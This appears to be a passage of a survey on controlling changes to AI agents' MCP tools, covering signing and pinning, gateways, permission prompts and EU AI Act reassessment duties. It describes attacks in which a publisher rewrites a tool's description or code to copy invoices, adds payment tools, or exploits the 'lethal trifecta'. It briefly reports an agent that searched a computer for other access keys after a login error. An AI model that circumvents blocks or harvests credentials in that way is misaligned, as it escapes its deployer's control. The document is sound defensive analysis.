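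*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) catalogues 38 threats to MCP systems, including some of the gaps that ETDI leaves. Its advice on pinning comes from ETDI. It includes only threats with documented evidence that somebody has carried them out, in a laboratory or in real use. Most of its integrity controls are in three entries, which cover tools that change after approval (MCP-16), compromised suppliers (MCP-26) and missing integrity checks (MCP-27).

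The three entries recommend signed definitions, stored fingerprints and fresh approval when a fingerprint changes, much as ETDI does. They go further and recommend that firms pin the outside code each server depends on, keep an inventory of it and scan it for known flaws. They also recommend that publishers' changes be recorded in a log that nobody can rewrite, and that firms monitor how tools behave over time. Monitoring is the only control on the list that might expose new code behind an old definition.

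MCP-38 treats rolling back to an earlier version of a tool as both a remedy and a threat. A firm should be able to return to a version it knows to be good, but an attacker may want to force it back to one with a known flaw. A signature check won't stop this, because the old version's signature is still valid. The firm therefore needs a record of which old versions it still accepts, and should limit who can order a rollback.

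In another of Shen and colleagues' scenarios, the web domain of a trusted server lapses and a stranger buys it. If the stranger's server presents the old signed definition unchanged, the fingerprint and the signature both match. In a different entry, the taxonomy recommends tying each server's identity to a key, which the client checks when it connects. The stranger's server would then fail the check unless the stranger had also obtained the old owner's private key.

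Shen and colleagues also compared five existing security products with their list. By their count, only one, Invariant's MCP-Scan, covered tools that change after approval, and none covered compromised suppliers or missing integrity checks. The categories they list for the five products add up to ten, although their text gives an upper limit of 18. They did not test the controls they recommend, so *MCP-38* is more useful as a checklist than as evidence that any particular control works.

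### Admitting a server without admitting all its tools

While ETDI starts from the individual tool, *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) starts from the server. Metere, whose company Enclawed makes agent software, wanted its agent to use Google's Gmail, Calendar and Drive servers without giving it every tool they offered, such as one that could delete a whole mailbox.

The design begins with a trust root, a list of public keys that the host accepts. The owner of each key may vouch for data only up to that key's sensitivity limit. In Enclawed's stricter mode, the host locks this list at startup so that nothing can add a key while the agent is running.

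The server publishes a clearance statement at a fixed web address. This short signed document gives the server's identity, publisher, version and clearance, which is the most sensitive class of data it may handle. The default scale runs from "public" through "internal" and "confidential" to higher levels. If the firm classes its invoices as internal, a server cleared only for public data can't receive them.

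Before the first tool call, the host checks that:

- the statement is for an MCP server;
- it carries a signature and names the signer's key;
- the key is in the trust root;
- the key has not expired;
- its owner may vouch for the claimed clearance;
- the signature matches the text;
- the clearance is high enough for the data;
- the server is at one of the web hosts named in the statement, if it names any.

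The process stops at the first failure. In strict mode, the host then refuses the connection, while in open mode it receives a warning and can explicitly choose to proceed.

Passing these checks admits the server but none of its tools. The host keeps a closed list of permitted tools for each server and refuses any other tool before sending anything over the network. It also repeats the clearance check at each call. An audit record stores admissions, warnings and refusals in a chain that reveals whether an entry has been removed or backdated. None of its four entry types covers a permitted tool call, so a firm needs another log to know what its agent did.

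For the office agent, this design would stop two of the changes described at the start. The host would refuse `pay_invoice` because it is not on the closed list. It would also refuse the currency server that the IT support agent installed, because that server has no entry, as long as the support agent can't edit the entries.

It would miss the other two. The clearance statement doesn't include the tools' descriptions, and the closed list checks only their names, so the reworded `send_email` passes, as does `read_invoices` after the publisher has rewritten its code. Metere concedes that admission is a "point-in-time guarantee" and leaves later changes to a separate monitor. That monitor would use the first definition it receives after admission as its baseline, which might already differ from the one the security team read. A firm could avoid this by loading the reviewed fingerprints into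 the monitor beforehand.

Google publishes no clearance statement, so this part of the design can't be used even in the case that motivated it. Enclawed instead signs a local file that describes the connection and lists the permitted tools. This protection comes from the company running the agent, so the closed list can be used today without Google's cooperation. Signed clearance statements can be used only if publishers provide them.

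Metere reports that all 48 of his automated tests passed. They included 31 attempts to get an unlisted tool past the gate with a misleading name and 12 invalid clearance statements, all of which the host refused without sending anything to a server. He then had a language model generate 27,025 different tool names and 14,378 forged statements, and the host refused those too. In a live test with Google's Gmail server, the host sent a permitted call and blocked one that was not on the list.

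The large numbers are less impressive than they look, because the gate compares names exactly and should refuse the 27,025th wrong name for the same reason as the first. Metere himself says that the result doesn't depend on how capable the model is. The hand-written tests were more useful, because they exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which had accepted a valid statement from the wrong web host. Still, these are a company's tests of its own product, and they check whether the gate follows its rules, not how much harm the rules would prevent in an ordinary firm.

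A stolen signing key would also be a problem. A key can have an expiry date, but individual statements do not expire, and there is no online way to cancel a compromised key. Metere lists statement expiry and online key cancellation as future work.

### Adoption by November 2026

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had not adopted signing or pinning of tool definitions by 26 November 2026, when its list of final and accepted proposals included neither. Proposal 1766, which would tie tool versions to fingerprints, was still open on 1 May, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), and was not on the November list. MCP Hangar, a project that controls traffic between agents and tool servers, decided to implement the proposal anyway and treat its own version as the de facto standard. At that point it still had to build the fingerprint extraction, the list of approved fingerprints and the approval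 process.

Metere wrote that he had not yet submitted his design to the protocol's maintainers, though his acknowledgements mention a companion proposal, number 2809. That proposal is not on the November list either. The list also omits the five proposals for annotations and related features that Model Context Protocol (2026) described as open in March. GitHub and OpenAI wrote one of these together, on trust and sensitivity, after running into gaps in real use.

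Hosts can adopt pinning without a change to the protocol. A standard reply to `tools/list` contains no fingerprint, as SecureW2's *MCP Rug Pull Attacks* points out, but a host can calculate one from the definition it receives. Signing is harder to adopt this way because the publisher has to create the signature and agree with the host on where to put it and how to check it.

Several add-ons already offer pinning. mcpseal changes the client's settings so that servers start through its own checking program. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for software that checks MCP traffic, defines how to fingerprint each tool's description and input format and compare the result with a stored baseline. The specification shows that Microsoft takes the idea seriously, but it doesn't establish that the company's own hosts pin tools by default.

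It is less certain whether any major host does this. Shen and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that current MCP clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes, but they did not report testing each host, and some hosts could have added alerts since. A firm should therefore test its own host by changing one word in a harmless tool's description and seeing whether the host prompts anyone to approve the change.

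### Code that the fingerprint does not cover

The main objection to tying approval to an exact version is that it checks a tool's definition but not its behavior. People approve `read_invoices` because of what it does with their invoices, but if the publisher rewrote the code to keep copies, the fingerprint of the definition would still match. A signature proves that the publisher wrote the definition, but it is no evidence that the publisher will behave well. Critics can reasonably add that a green tick next to "signed and unchanged" may make people trust a tool more than they should.

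Supporters of pinning have three replies, which work best in different places.

If the tool runs locally, the host can fingerprint the whole package as well as the definition, and refuse any change to the files, even if the tool's description stays the same. The fingerprint has to cover the outside code the package depends on, but it can still miss code loaded at run time. Shen and colleagues describe a server that loads its main code from another website when it runs, so that code can change without changing the approved package. A reviewer should reject such a server or insist that it load only fixed, fingerprinted files.

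For a remote tool, the nearest equivalent is remote attestation. Special hardware in the publisher's machine measures the program as it loads and signs the measurement with a key that is hard to extract. Before sending any data, the client compares this measurement with that of the approved program. The attestation in Metere's design is instead a signed claim about a server's identity and clearance, and it includes no measurement of the server's code.

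Remote attestation could in principle answer the objection for `read_invoices`, but it would be difficult for a small publisher. The company would need suitable hardware, and it would have to let somebody review the program and link the review to the measurement. Each bug fix would change the measurement and require another approval. A program that behaves exactly as reviewed can still pass invoices to a second machine that nobody has measured, so the reviewer also has to check where the data goes.

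The remaining defence is to limit what a tool can reach, so that an undetected change does less damage. Shen and colleagues recommend running servers in isolated containers with few privileges and blocking all outgoing connections except those on an approved list. They cite a Docker analysis in which 33 per cent of tools allowed unrestricted network access. If the invoice tool ran locally under these rules, new code could still copy the invoices but would have trouble sending them anywhere.

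The firm can't put a remote server in a container, so it can only limit what it sends and which accounts the server can use. It could give the invoice server a login that can read invoices but not pay them, and withhold old invoices that the agent doesn't need. The server would still receive current invoices, including suppliers' names and prices, because it needs them to work.

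## Control by the organisation that runs the agent

Only the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent, can decide which of its data and accounts a tool may use. Some writers go further and would put the deployer in charge of the whole tool set. They argue that although a publisher knows its own tool and a registry may know thousands, only the deployer knows what its agent can read, which other tools the agent has and how much harm the deployer could tolerate.

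This argument is strongest when it concerns combinations of tools. In a March 2026 post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) write that a tool such as `search_emails` is neither safe nor dangerous on its own. They borrow the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, take in content from strangers and send information out. An attacker who controls one piece of that content may be able to make the agent send out the private data.

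The office agent already has all three abilities: it reads private invoices, takes in text that suppliers wrote, and can send messages outside the firm with `send_email`. A registry that examined `read_invoices` and `send_email` separately could reasonably pass both. The firm's security team can see that one agent has both, and might let it email only suppliers' known addresses.

Tolerance for harm differs between firms, and even within one. Brandes scores a tool's authority by where it runs, so the same software package can score 1 out of 3 in a throwaway test environment and 3 in a live system. A test laboratory and an accounts department could both be right to reach different decisions about the same invoice server.

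The firm still needs a way to act on what it knows. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes most of the available controls, but does not measure how well they work. All three authors work for companies that sell security or compliance products.

### A deletion tool that arrives in an update

GitHub, which stores programmers' code, has an official tool server that offered more than 90 tools when Errico and colleagues wrote. Some only read, while others, such as `delete_file`, can do real damage. Suppose an update adds `delete_repository`, which removes an entire project. According to Errico and colleagues, almost all hosts enable new tools as soon as a server offers them, so the agent could now delete projects without anyone having agreed to it. (They don't explain how they checked the hosts.)

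A permitted-tool list names the tools the agent may use and blocks everything else. If the agent calls an unlisted tool, such as `delete_repository`, it gets a reply that the tool is unavailable and receives no data from the service behind it. The user sees a notice that the agent tried to use an unapproved tool. Without the notice, the user would see only that the agent had stopped working, and might look for a way around the problem. An administrator then reads the tool's definition and approves the tool, refuses it or stops the agent from discovering it again.

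The list has to name individual tools. If the firm approves GitHub's server as a whole, it also approves `delete_repository`. Like Metere's closed list, a list of names also needs fingerprints to detect when the description of a tool such as `send_email` has changed but its name hasn't.

OpenAI's ChatGPT gives organisations some of this control. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, only administrators and owners can publish a custom MCP connection in a shared workspace, and the organisation is responsible for verifying that the server is safe. ChatGPT also has separate settings for which actions are available and when it asks before taking one. This is useful because a firm may want to remove a deletion tool altogether but keep an email tool and have the user confirm each email before it is sent.

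### Gateways, credentials and logs

A firm with 500 users can't easily maintain 500 separate lists of permitted tools. It can route all calls through a gateway, a program that sits between the agents and the tool servers. The gateway checks each request against a single list, passes it on if the tool is permitted, examines the reply and records what happened. It can also scan for passwords or personal data and remove them. When the administrator blocks a tool at the gateway, the change applies to every user.

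Brandes describes one such product, from the internet company Cloudflare. It puts several tool servers behind a single address and lets administrators choose which tools each agent can see. Its log includes the tool's name, whether the call succeeded and the user's email address.

A gateway adds a delay to every call. Errico and colleagues aim for a delay that users won't notice but give no measurements. Somebody also has to run the gateway, and it is a single point of failure. If it breaks down, the firm must either stop all calls or let them through unchecked, and it should decide which beforehand.

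They also claim that users cannot bypass the gateway or install unapproved servers. This is true only if the firm also controls the users' computers. Otherwise, an employee could connect another host directly to a tool server. Brandes notes that Cloudflare offers a way to detect "Shadow MCP", meaning remote servers that staff use without going through the gateway. Errico and colleagues would forbid local servers on users' machines unless the firm has reviewed them.

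Narrow credentials limit the damage when a list or gateway fails. If the agent's login can only read invoices, `pay_invoice` won't work even if somebody approves it by mistake. Many firms instead give all their staff one shared access key. The log then shows every action under the same identity, and a thief who steals the key from one computer gets the whole organisation's access.

Personal logins help only if the server can distinguish between users, and many servers give each user either full access or none. In that case, a firm can build its own narrower tool. Errico and colleagues contrast the official server of the database company Snowflake, which accepts any query, with a tool like `get_revenue_for_month`, which runs one query that the firm's data team has checked. The firm has to maintain such tools itself, which is perhaps why many firms settle for the general one.

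Credentials matter even more because agents try to get around obstacles. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and searched the computer's files for other access keys. An office agent that can't use `pay_invoice` might look for another way to pay the bill.

Logs help a firm work out what happened, but they don't prevent it. For each action, Errico and colleagues would record the user, the time, the original request, the tool, its inputs and the full response. Such a log would show which suppliers received a mistaken email. It probably wouldn't show that the email tool secretly copied messages to an attacker, because the server added the extra address after receiving an ordinary request.

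### Labels written by the publisher

Asking the user about every call would be tedious, so a host needs a way to decide which calls to ask about. The annotations in a tool's definition include four yes-or-no labels for whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe and whether the tool deals with the outside world. A host might run a read-only tool without asking and show a warning before running a destructive one.

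If a publisher supplies no labels, the host should assume by default that the tool can change or destroy things, is unsafe to call repeatedly and connects to outside systems.

But the publisher writes the labels, and a dishonest publisher can mark a tool as read-only when it deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original discussion how a client could use a label it can't trust. The maintainers compromised by calling the labels hints. A client must distrust them by default but may rely on them more if it has reason to trust the server. A false label can be worse than none, because a tool falsely marked "read-only" may run without the prompt that an unlabelled tool would trigger by default.

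The labels are therefore useful to a firm that runs its own tool servers or buys them from a supplier it has good reason to trust. A firm has little reason to rely on labels from a supplier it doesn't know. Even an accurate label describes only one tool, not the risk of combining it with others. `read_invoices` is correctly labelled read-only, yet it supplies both the private data and the strangers' text in the office agent's risky combination.

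Few products make much use of the labels. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, many servers ship without them, and in March 2026 no client displayed them in its approval prompts. The maintainers name GitHub's read-only mode as the closest example in real use, and about 17 per cent of its users turn it on. For a firm that needs a guarantee, they recommend network controls or a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach.

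### How many applications ask for approval

MCP's own principles emphasise approval of individual tool calls. However, *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that use MCP tools and found that 62.8 per cent require no approval before a tool runs.

The researchers searched GitHub for likely projects and discarded very small ones and those with fewer than ten stars. A language model then picked out the applications that connect to tool servers. The researchers read the code of 50 applications to develop categories, which a second model used to classify the rest. They resolved most of the doubtful cases by hand. In a final check of 30 applications, 96.5 per cent of the model's labels were correct.

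| Control | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Keeps logs of tool activity | 90.8% |
| Lets the user enable or disable servers or tools | 77.2% |
| Requires approval before a tool runs | 37.2% |
| Has neither an enable/disable list nor an approval step | 20.0% |

The 62.8 per cent figure overstates the problem, since many of these applications have a list. The most common arrangement, in 40.0 per cent of applications, combines logs and a list with no approval step. Whether such a list would stop `delete_repository` depends on whether it covers individual tools or whole servers, and Majeed and colleagues count both kinds together. The share of applications that would hold back a new tool could therefore be well below 77.2 per cent.

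The study gives every application equal weight, so a hobby project with a dozen stars counts as much as a program with a million users. The sample includes no commercial products with private code, and about a fifth of it consists of tools for building and testing AI systems. The researchers read the code without running it, so the results show which controls exist but not how often people leave them on.

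### What people do with the prompts

When applications do ask for permission, people nearly always agree. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97 per cent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97 per cent of requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97 per cent of them. To find out whether users notice harmful requests, somebody has to show them one that they should refuse.

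Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands when they appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent when they appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to promote an automatic checker that replaces the prompts. For both reasons, the share of dangerous commands caught elsewhere may differ from 13.6 per cent, but neither easily explains why the testers did so much worse later in a session.

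People give more flattering accounts of their own behaviour. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

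In research by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 per cent of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 per cent said they look harder at unexpected requests. This could help with `delete_repository`, whose name makes the risk clear, but not with a rewritten `read_invoices`, because the prompt would look exactly as it did before.

Accountants and clerks may behave differently from programmers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3 per cent of the actions that went beyond the request.

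That figure includes a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people approved and many travellers would welcome. Without that call, the approval rate falls to about 32 per cent. But 12 of the 34 let the assistant read their private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. Nothing real was at stake, so people may have been less cautious than they would be at home.

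Yan also let people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most rules still called for a prompt. When the assistant then asked, they approved 66.8 per cent of the actions they had not requested. This group blocked fewer unrequested actions than the people who had decided on each one. Yan added some participants to this group after the original random assignment, so the exact difference is less certain than the heavy use of "ask me".

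Poor approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action had been approved automatically, often because users had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what approval would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code is in the file run. Similarly, a request to call `read_invoices` doesn't show what the tool will do.

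### Fewer prompts, and who answers them

Host makers have tried several ways to reduce permission prompts. "Always allow" is the simplest, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that it widens what the user trusts without the user noticing. If a user chose it for `send_email` in March, a host that stores only the tool's name would still apply that choice in June, even if the tool had changed. A sandbox is safer. The host lets the agent act freely inside it and asks the user only when the agent needs to leave. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 per cent. However, someone has to set up the sandbox correctly, and an agent whose job is to email suppliers has to leave it often.

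Anthropic's automatic checker, auto mode, uses a language model to judge each risky call against what the user asked for. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the test with 1,053 people. In an earlier test, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic wrote at the time that the checker could not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

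The checker would help with only some of the changes made to tools after review. It could stop `pay_invoice` if the user had asked only for a list of bills. But it doesn't read the results that tools return and has no access to the publisher's code, so a call to the rewritten `read_invoices` would look normal.

A firm can also have an administrator review tool changes for everybody, instead of having the host ask each user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its agents use 96 tools, 5 per cent of them change each week, and 500 people use all of them. That makes 96 × 0.05 = 4.8 changes a week. The administrator would need to do about 5 reviews a week, whereas asking every user about every change would produce 4.8 × 500 = 2,400 prompts.

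If each prompt takes 20 seconds, the staff spend about 13 hours a week on them. In the same time, an administrator could spend nearly three hours on each change, enough to read the new definition properly and test the tool. If each person used only a fifth of the tools, there would be 480 prompts and the saving would be much smaller.

Five extra prompts a week would add little to users' workload, but they would arrive among the ordinary requests that users have learned to approve. If Anthropic's 13.6 per cent applied here, which is far from certain, about 68 of the 500 users would refuse a dangerous change and 432 would accept it. The refusals could still protect other users if they reached an administrator who could block the tool, so a firm should collect them even if it reviews changes centrally.

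With central review, one mistake by the administrator affects all 500 people. None of these studies tested how often a security team notices a harmful change to a tool. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of single requests, which is weak evidence that people take larger and rarer decisions more seriously. Some users may have rejected a plan simply because they preferred another one.

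### Small firms and private users

Central review is much less worthwhile for small firms, because it takes about the same amount of work however many people it protects. A company with ten employees and the same 96 tools would still need 4.8 reviews a week but would save only 48 prompts. In a company that size, the administrator is probably the owner or whoever is good with computers.

The simplest remedy is to use fewer tools. With ten tools and the same rate of change, the company would have to review about one change every two weeks. It could also rent a gateway, although it would then depend on the gateway's supplier to set sensible defaults.

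Default settings matter more to small firms than to large ones. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains that apps are on by default in ChatGPT's Business plan. An administrator can turn an app off for the whole workspace, but only the Enterprise and Edu plans offer controls for different roles. Turning off an app also doesn't necessarily remove the skills that came with it, so a small firm could reasonably believe it had withdrawn a tool while its agent still had the instructions.

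Private users have no administrator. They can keep the number of tools small, choose a read-only mode where there is one, and give the agent a separate account with little in it. These choices work even if the user later stops reading the prompts. Standing rules seem less promising, because Yan's participants often chose to be asked and then said yes.

In practice, the company that makes the host increasingly decides for whoever runs the agent. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that its automatic checker would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. This is probably an improvement for someone who would otherwise approve nearly everything, but it leaves whoever runs the agent with little control over its tools.

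## A legal duty on the agent's provider to reassess

A deployer reviews its agent's tools mainly to protect itself. Suppose a retailer buys an agent that screens job applications. The retailer has good reason to guard its data and money, but the applicants may have more at stake, and they have no say in which tools the agent uses. Supporters of a legal duty argue that whoever places such an agent on the market should have to know what it can do and reassess it when that changes.

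The European Union's AI Act imposes such a duty on the "provider". This is the company, public body or person that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A firm that builds an agent for its own staff can therefore be both a provider and a deployer.

It makes some sense to put the duty on the provider, which may sell the same recruitment agent to hundreds of employers and decides what kinds of tools the agent can connect to. But the provider is less able to know what happens afterwards, because an employer may connect tools the provider has never heard of.

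### What the provider assesses

The duty applies only to high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are, or are safety components of, regulated products that an outside body must check, such as many medical devices. Others are high-risk because their provider intends them for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. The underlying technology makes no difference. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one with the same design that summarises meeting notes is not.

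Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must carry out or obtain a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For the recruitment agent, as for most uses in Annex III, the provider does this assessment itself, without an outside body. Providers therefore often reassess their own work, although the authorities can demand the documentation and even the source code.

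The provider assesses the system for its intended purpose, meaning the use, context and conditions that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), providers should describe what the system can do and leave no ambiguity about its scope. If the recruitment agent's purpose is to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs, the assessment covers that purpose and the tools the agent had at the time. The provider can then use the assessment as a baseline for judging later changes.

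### When a change requires a new assessment

The test for a "substantial modification" is in Article 3(23) of the Act, and the EU left it alone when it amended the Act in July 2026. The current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy. A change to a system already on the market or in service is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions:

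1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies the test to a retailer with a screening system much like this one. The retailer's personnel department starts using the system to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' video recordings. If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, Schnurr considers them likely to be a substantial modification. By contrast, an unforeseen update that corrects a calendar tool's time zones probably affects neither compliance nor purpose.

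A foreseen change doesn't count even if its effects are large. This gives providers a reason to think ahead, but also to claim that they foresaw as much as possible.

Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the same deployer keeps using the system. The provider may not have to repeat every test, however. Schnurr points to the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding guide to EU product rules, which lets a manufacturer skip tests of anything the modification did not affect. If the recruitment agent gained a video tool, the provider would have to test the video scores for accuracy and bias, but it could probably reuse its evidence about the calendar.

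Article 43(4) also contains an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The exception fits tools poorly, because an agent can gain a tool without learning anything or having its model changed. The provider may not need the exception, though, since Article 3(23) already excludes changes it foresaw or planned. That seems the natural reading of the two articles together, but in June 2026 Schnurr was still waiting for the Commission's guidance on substantial modification.

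It is also unclear whether an outside publisher's update always counts as a change to the agent. Schnurr lists the addition of external tools among the changes that can affect compliance. But a publisher may rewrite only the code behind a tool the agent already has, in which case nothing changes on the provider's side.

Schnurr describes a similar problem in a hospital. One supplier recalibrates a system that scores patients' risk before surgery. Another supplier's alarm system on the ward uses those scores, and may now receive values outside the range its supplier validated it for. The alarm system could then perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Schnurr doesn't think it's obvious where in such a chain the modification took place, or which supplier should be responsible for it.

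### The new dates

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. Under the July 2026 amendments, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses listed in Annex III, including the recruitment agent, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products and their safety components. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the EU postponed the rules so that technical standards and other support would be ready first.

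If the provider puts its recruitment agent on the market in November 2027, before the high-risk rules take effect, the rules will apply only if the agent's design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A new tool could therefore bring an older agent under the rules for the first time. This gives the provider an incentive to avoid changing an older agent, which could be bad for applicants if the agent needs improvement.

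### Behaviour that the provider cannot trace

Nannini and colleagues make the most detailed argument for applying these rules to agents' tools. They distinguish between agents that behave as their provider anticipated, agents that keep learning after release, and agents that drift in ways nobody planned. An agent could drift by using tools in new ways, building up a memory that changes how it works, or combining tools to do something outside its documented purpose.

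They argue that an agent's choice of tools from a documented catalogue is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented this behaviour and assessed its risks. This follows fairly directly from Article 3(23). If the recruitment agent was assessed with a calendar and an email tool, using one and then the other doesn't change the system. The law firm Bristows makes the point more cautiously, writing that such behaviour is "unlikely" to be a substantial modification.

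But the argument assumes that the catalogue still describes the tools, and a publisher can change a tool without changing its description. In that case, the provider foresaw that the agent would choose the tool, but not how the tool would change. Nannini and colleagues mainly address changes in the agent's own behaviour, so their category of anticipated behaviour doesn't settle what happens when a publisher changes a tool.

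Unforeseen tool use is harder to classify. Suppose the recruitment agent starts using its web search tool to look up applicants' social media accounts, although the provider expected it to look up only job titles. This might affect accuracy and bias, and so meet the second condition. Using the tool to find the retailer's opening hours would be just as unforeseen but would hardly justify a new assessment.

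A prior question is also whether the agent has changed at all, since it has the same model and tools and has only done something new with them. One could say instead that the original assessment was incomplete, which would be a different problem for the provider. Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that the Blue Guide's test for modified software was designed for separate updates, whereas an agent's behaviour may shift gradually without any update.

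Finally, they argue that a provider that can't detect when its agent has drifted can't show that the agent still behaves as assessed. In their view, the provider therefore fails to meet the requirements for human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after release. They conclude that, under current law, high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot be placed on the EU market.

That claim was wrong about the dates when the paper was published in April 2026, because the high-risk requirements had not begun to apply, and it is further off now. Elsewhere the paper says, more carefully, that the requirements bind systems placed on the market after the applicable dates. As a prediction of how the rules will work, the claim is the paper's interpretation and not settled law. The paper reports that by early 2026 the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on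 agents or their use of tools. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

The reading is also very strict. The Act requires human oversight to suit a system's risks, autonomy and context, which is not the same as requiring the provider to detect every deviation. Nannini and colleagues write that nobody has yet published the methods needed to demonstrate conformity for drift in systems of several agents. On their reading, providers of such high-risk systems would have to keep them off the market until somebody develops those methods. Nannini and colleagues might accept that result, but regulators could well prefer a less demanding standard.

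A narrower version of the argument is much more convincing. A provider that keeps no record of the tools its agent had when it was assessed can't compare the current agent with the assessed one. The provider then can't tell whether it must reassess the agent, or give a good answer if an authority asks.

### Dated snapshots

Nannini and colleagues propose that the provider keep dated snapshots of the agent's tool catalogue, memory and permission rules. The provider would also continuously compare the agent's behaviour with the original assessment, using software that raises an alert when the difference passes a set threshold. It would then follow a written procedure to decide whether the change is a substantial modification.

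The recruitment agent's provider might track what share of applicants from each age group reaches the shortlist. If that share fell sharply for older applicants in May, the provider could compare the April and May snapshots and might find a new description for the tool that extracts text from CVs. Without the snapshots, it would see the fall but have trouble finding the cause. Bristows adds that a documented baseline gives the provider evidence of where the assessed system ends and a modification begins.

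Snapshots at fixed intervals can miss short-lived changes. Suppose the provider takes one every Monday, and a publisher rewrites a tool's description on Tuesday and restores it on Friday. The snapshots before and after will be identical, even though the agent ranked applicants using the rewritten description for three days. The provider should therefore also record every change to a tool definition when the host receives it, and log which version each call used. The fingerprints that hosts use for pinning would do this with little overhead.

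A snapshot misses new code on a publisher's server, as does a fingerprint of the tool's definition. Measuring the agent's behaviour can help detect such code if it changes the agent's rankings, but not if it only copies the CVs.

The provider may also struggle to explain why the agent chose a particular tool. Bristows recommends recording the reasons, but warns that a log of the model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect what drove its behaviour. A record of the available tools and the agent's calls explains less but is probably more reliable.

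### Too many assessments, or none

An obvious objection is that nobody can run a new conformity assessment for every new tool. At 4.8 tool changes a week, the rate in the invented example of central review, a provider would have to run about 250 assessments a year. It would have time for little else, and it might put off security fixes to avoid the paperwork.

Never reassessing is no better. An agent that starts with a calendar tool might gain access to applicants' files in one update, web search in another and the ability to send rejection letters in a third. Each addition could look modest on its own, but together they would let the agent reject people because of something it found online, without anyone having assessed the combination.

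Schnurr takes both sides of the problem seriously. He warns that a very broad reading of substantial modification would discourage providers from improving their systems, and thinks routine updates should normally stay outside it. To catch the gradual build-up of risk, he suggests a periodic check of whether a series of small updates has together become a substantial modification, though he notes that this too would add to the burden. (Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which his paper appeared. They have an interest in lighter rules, but the paper states that its views are the author's own.)

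Another reply to the objection is that the first assessment can cover a limited class of tools. Schnurr observes that a provider can choose how broadly to define that assessment. The recruitment agent's provider could cover any calendar tool that shows when interviewers are free and books appointments, but can't read applications or send data elsewhere. Replacing one such calendar with another would then be a planned change and need no new assessment. A tool that scored applicants' facial expressions would fall outside the class.

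This duty seems the most workable answer, but it depends on how the provider defines the class of tools it foresaw. If the class were "any tool useful in recruitment", the provider could call almost any new tool foreseen, and the duty would have little effect. For most Annex III uses, no outside body checks the definition before the agent goes on sale. A provider that defines a broad class should therefore supply evidence that the agent meets the requirements across the whole class, which would discourage providers from defining it too broadly.

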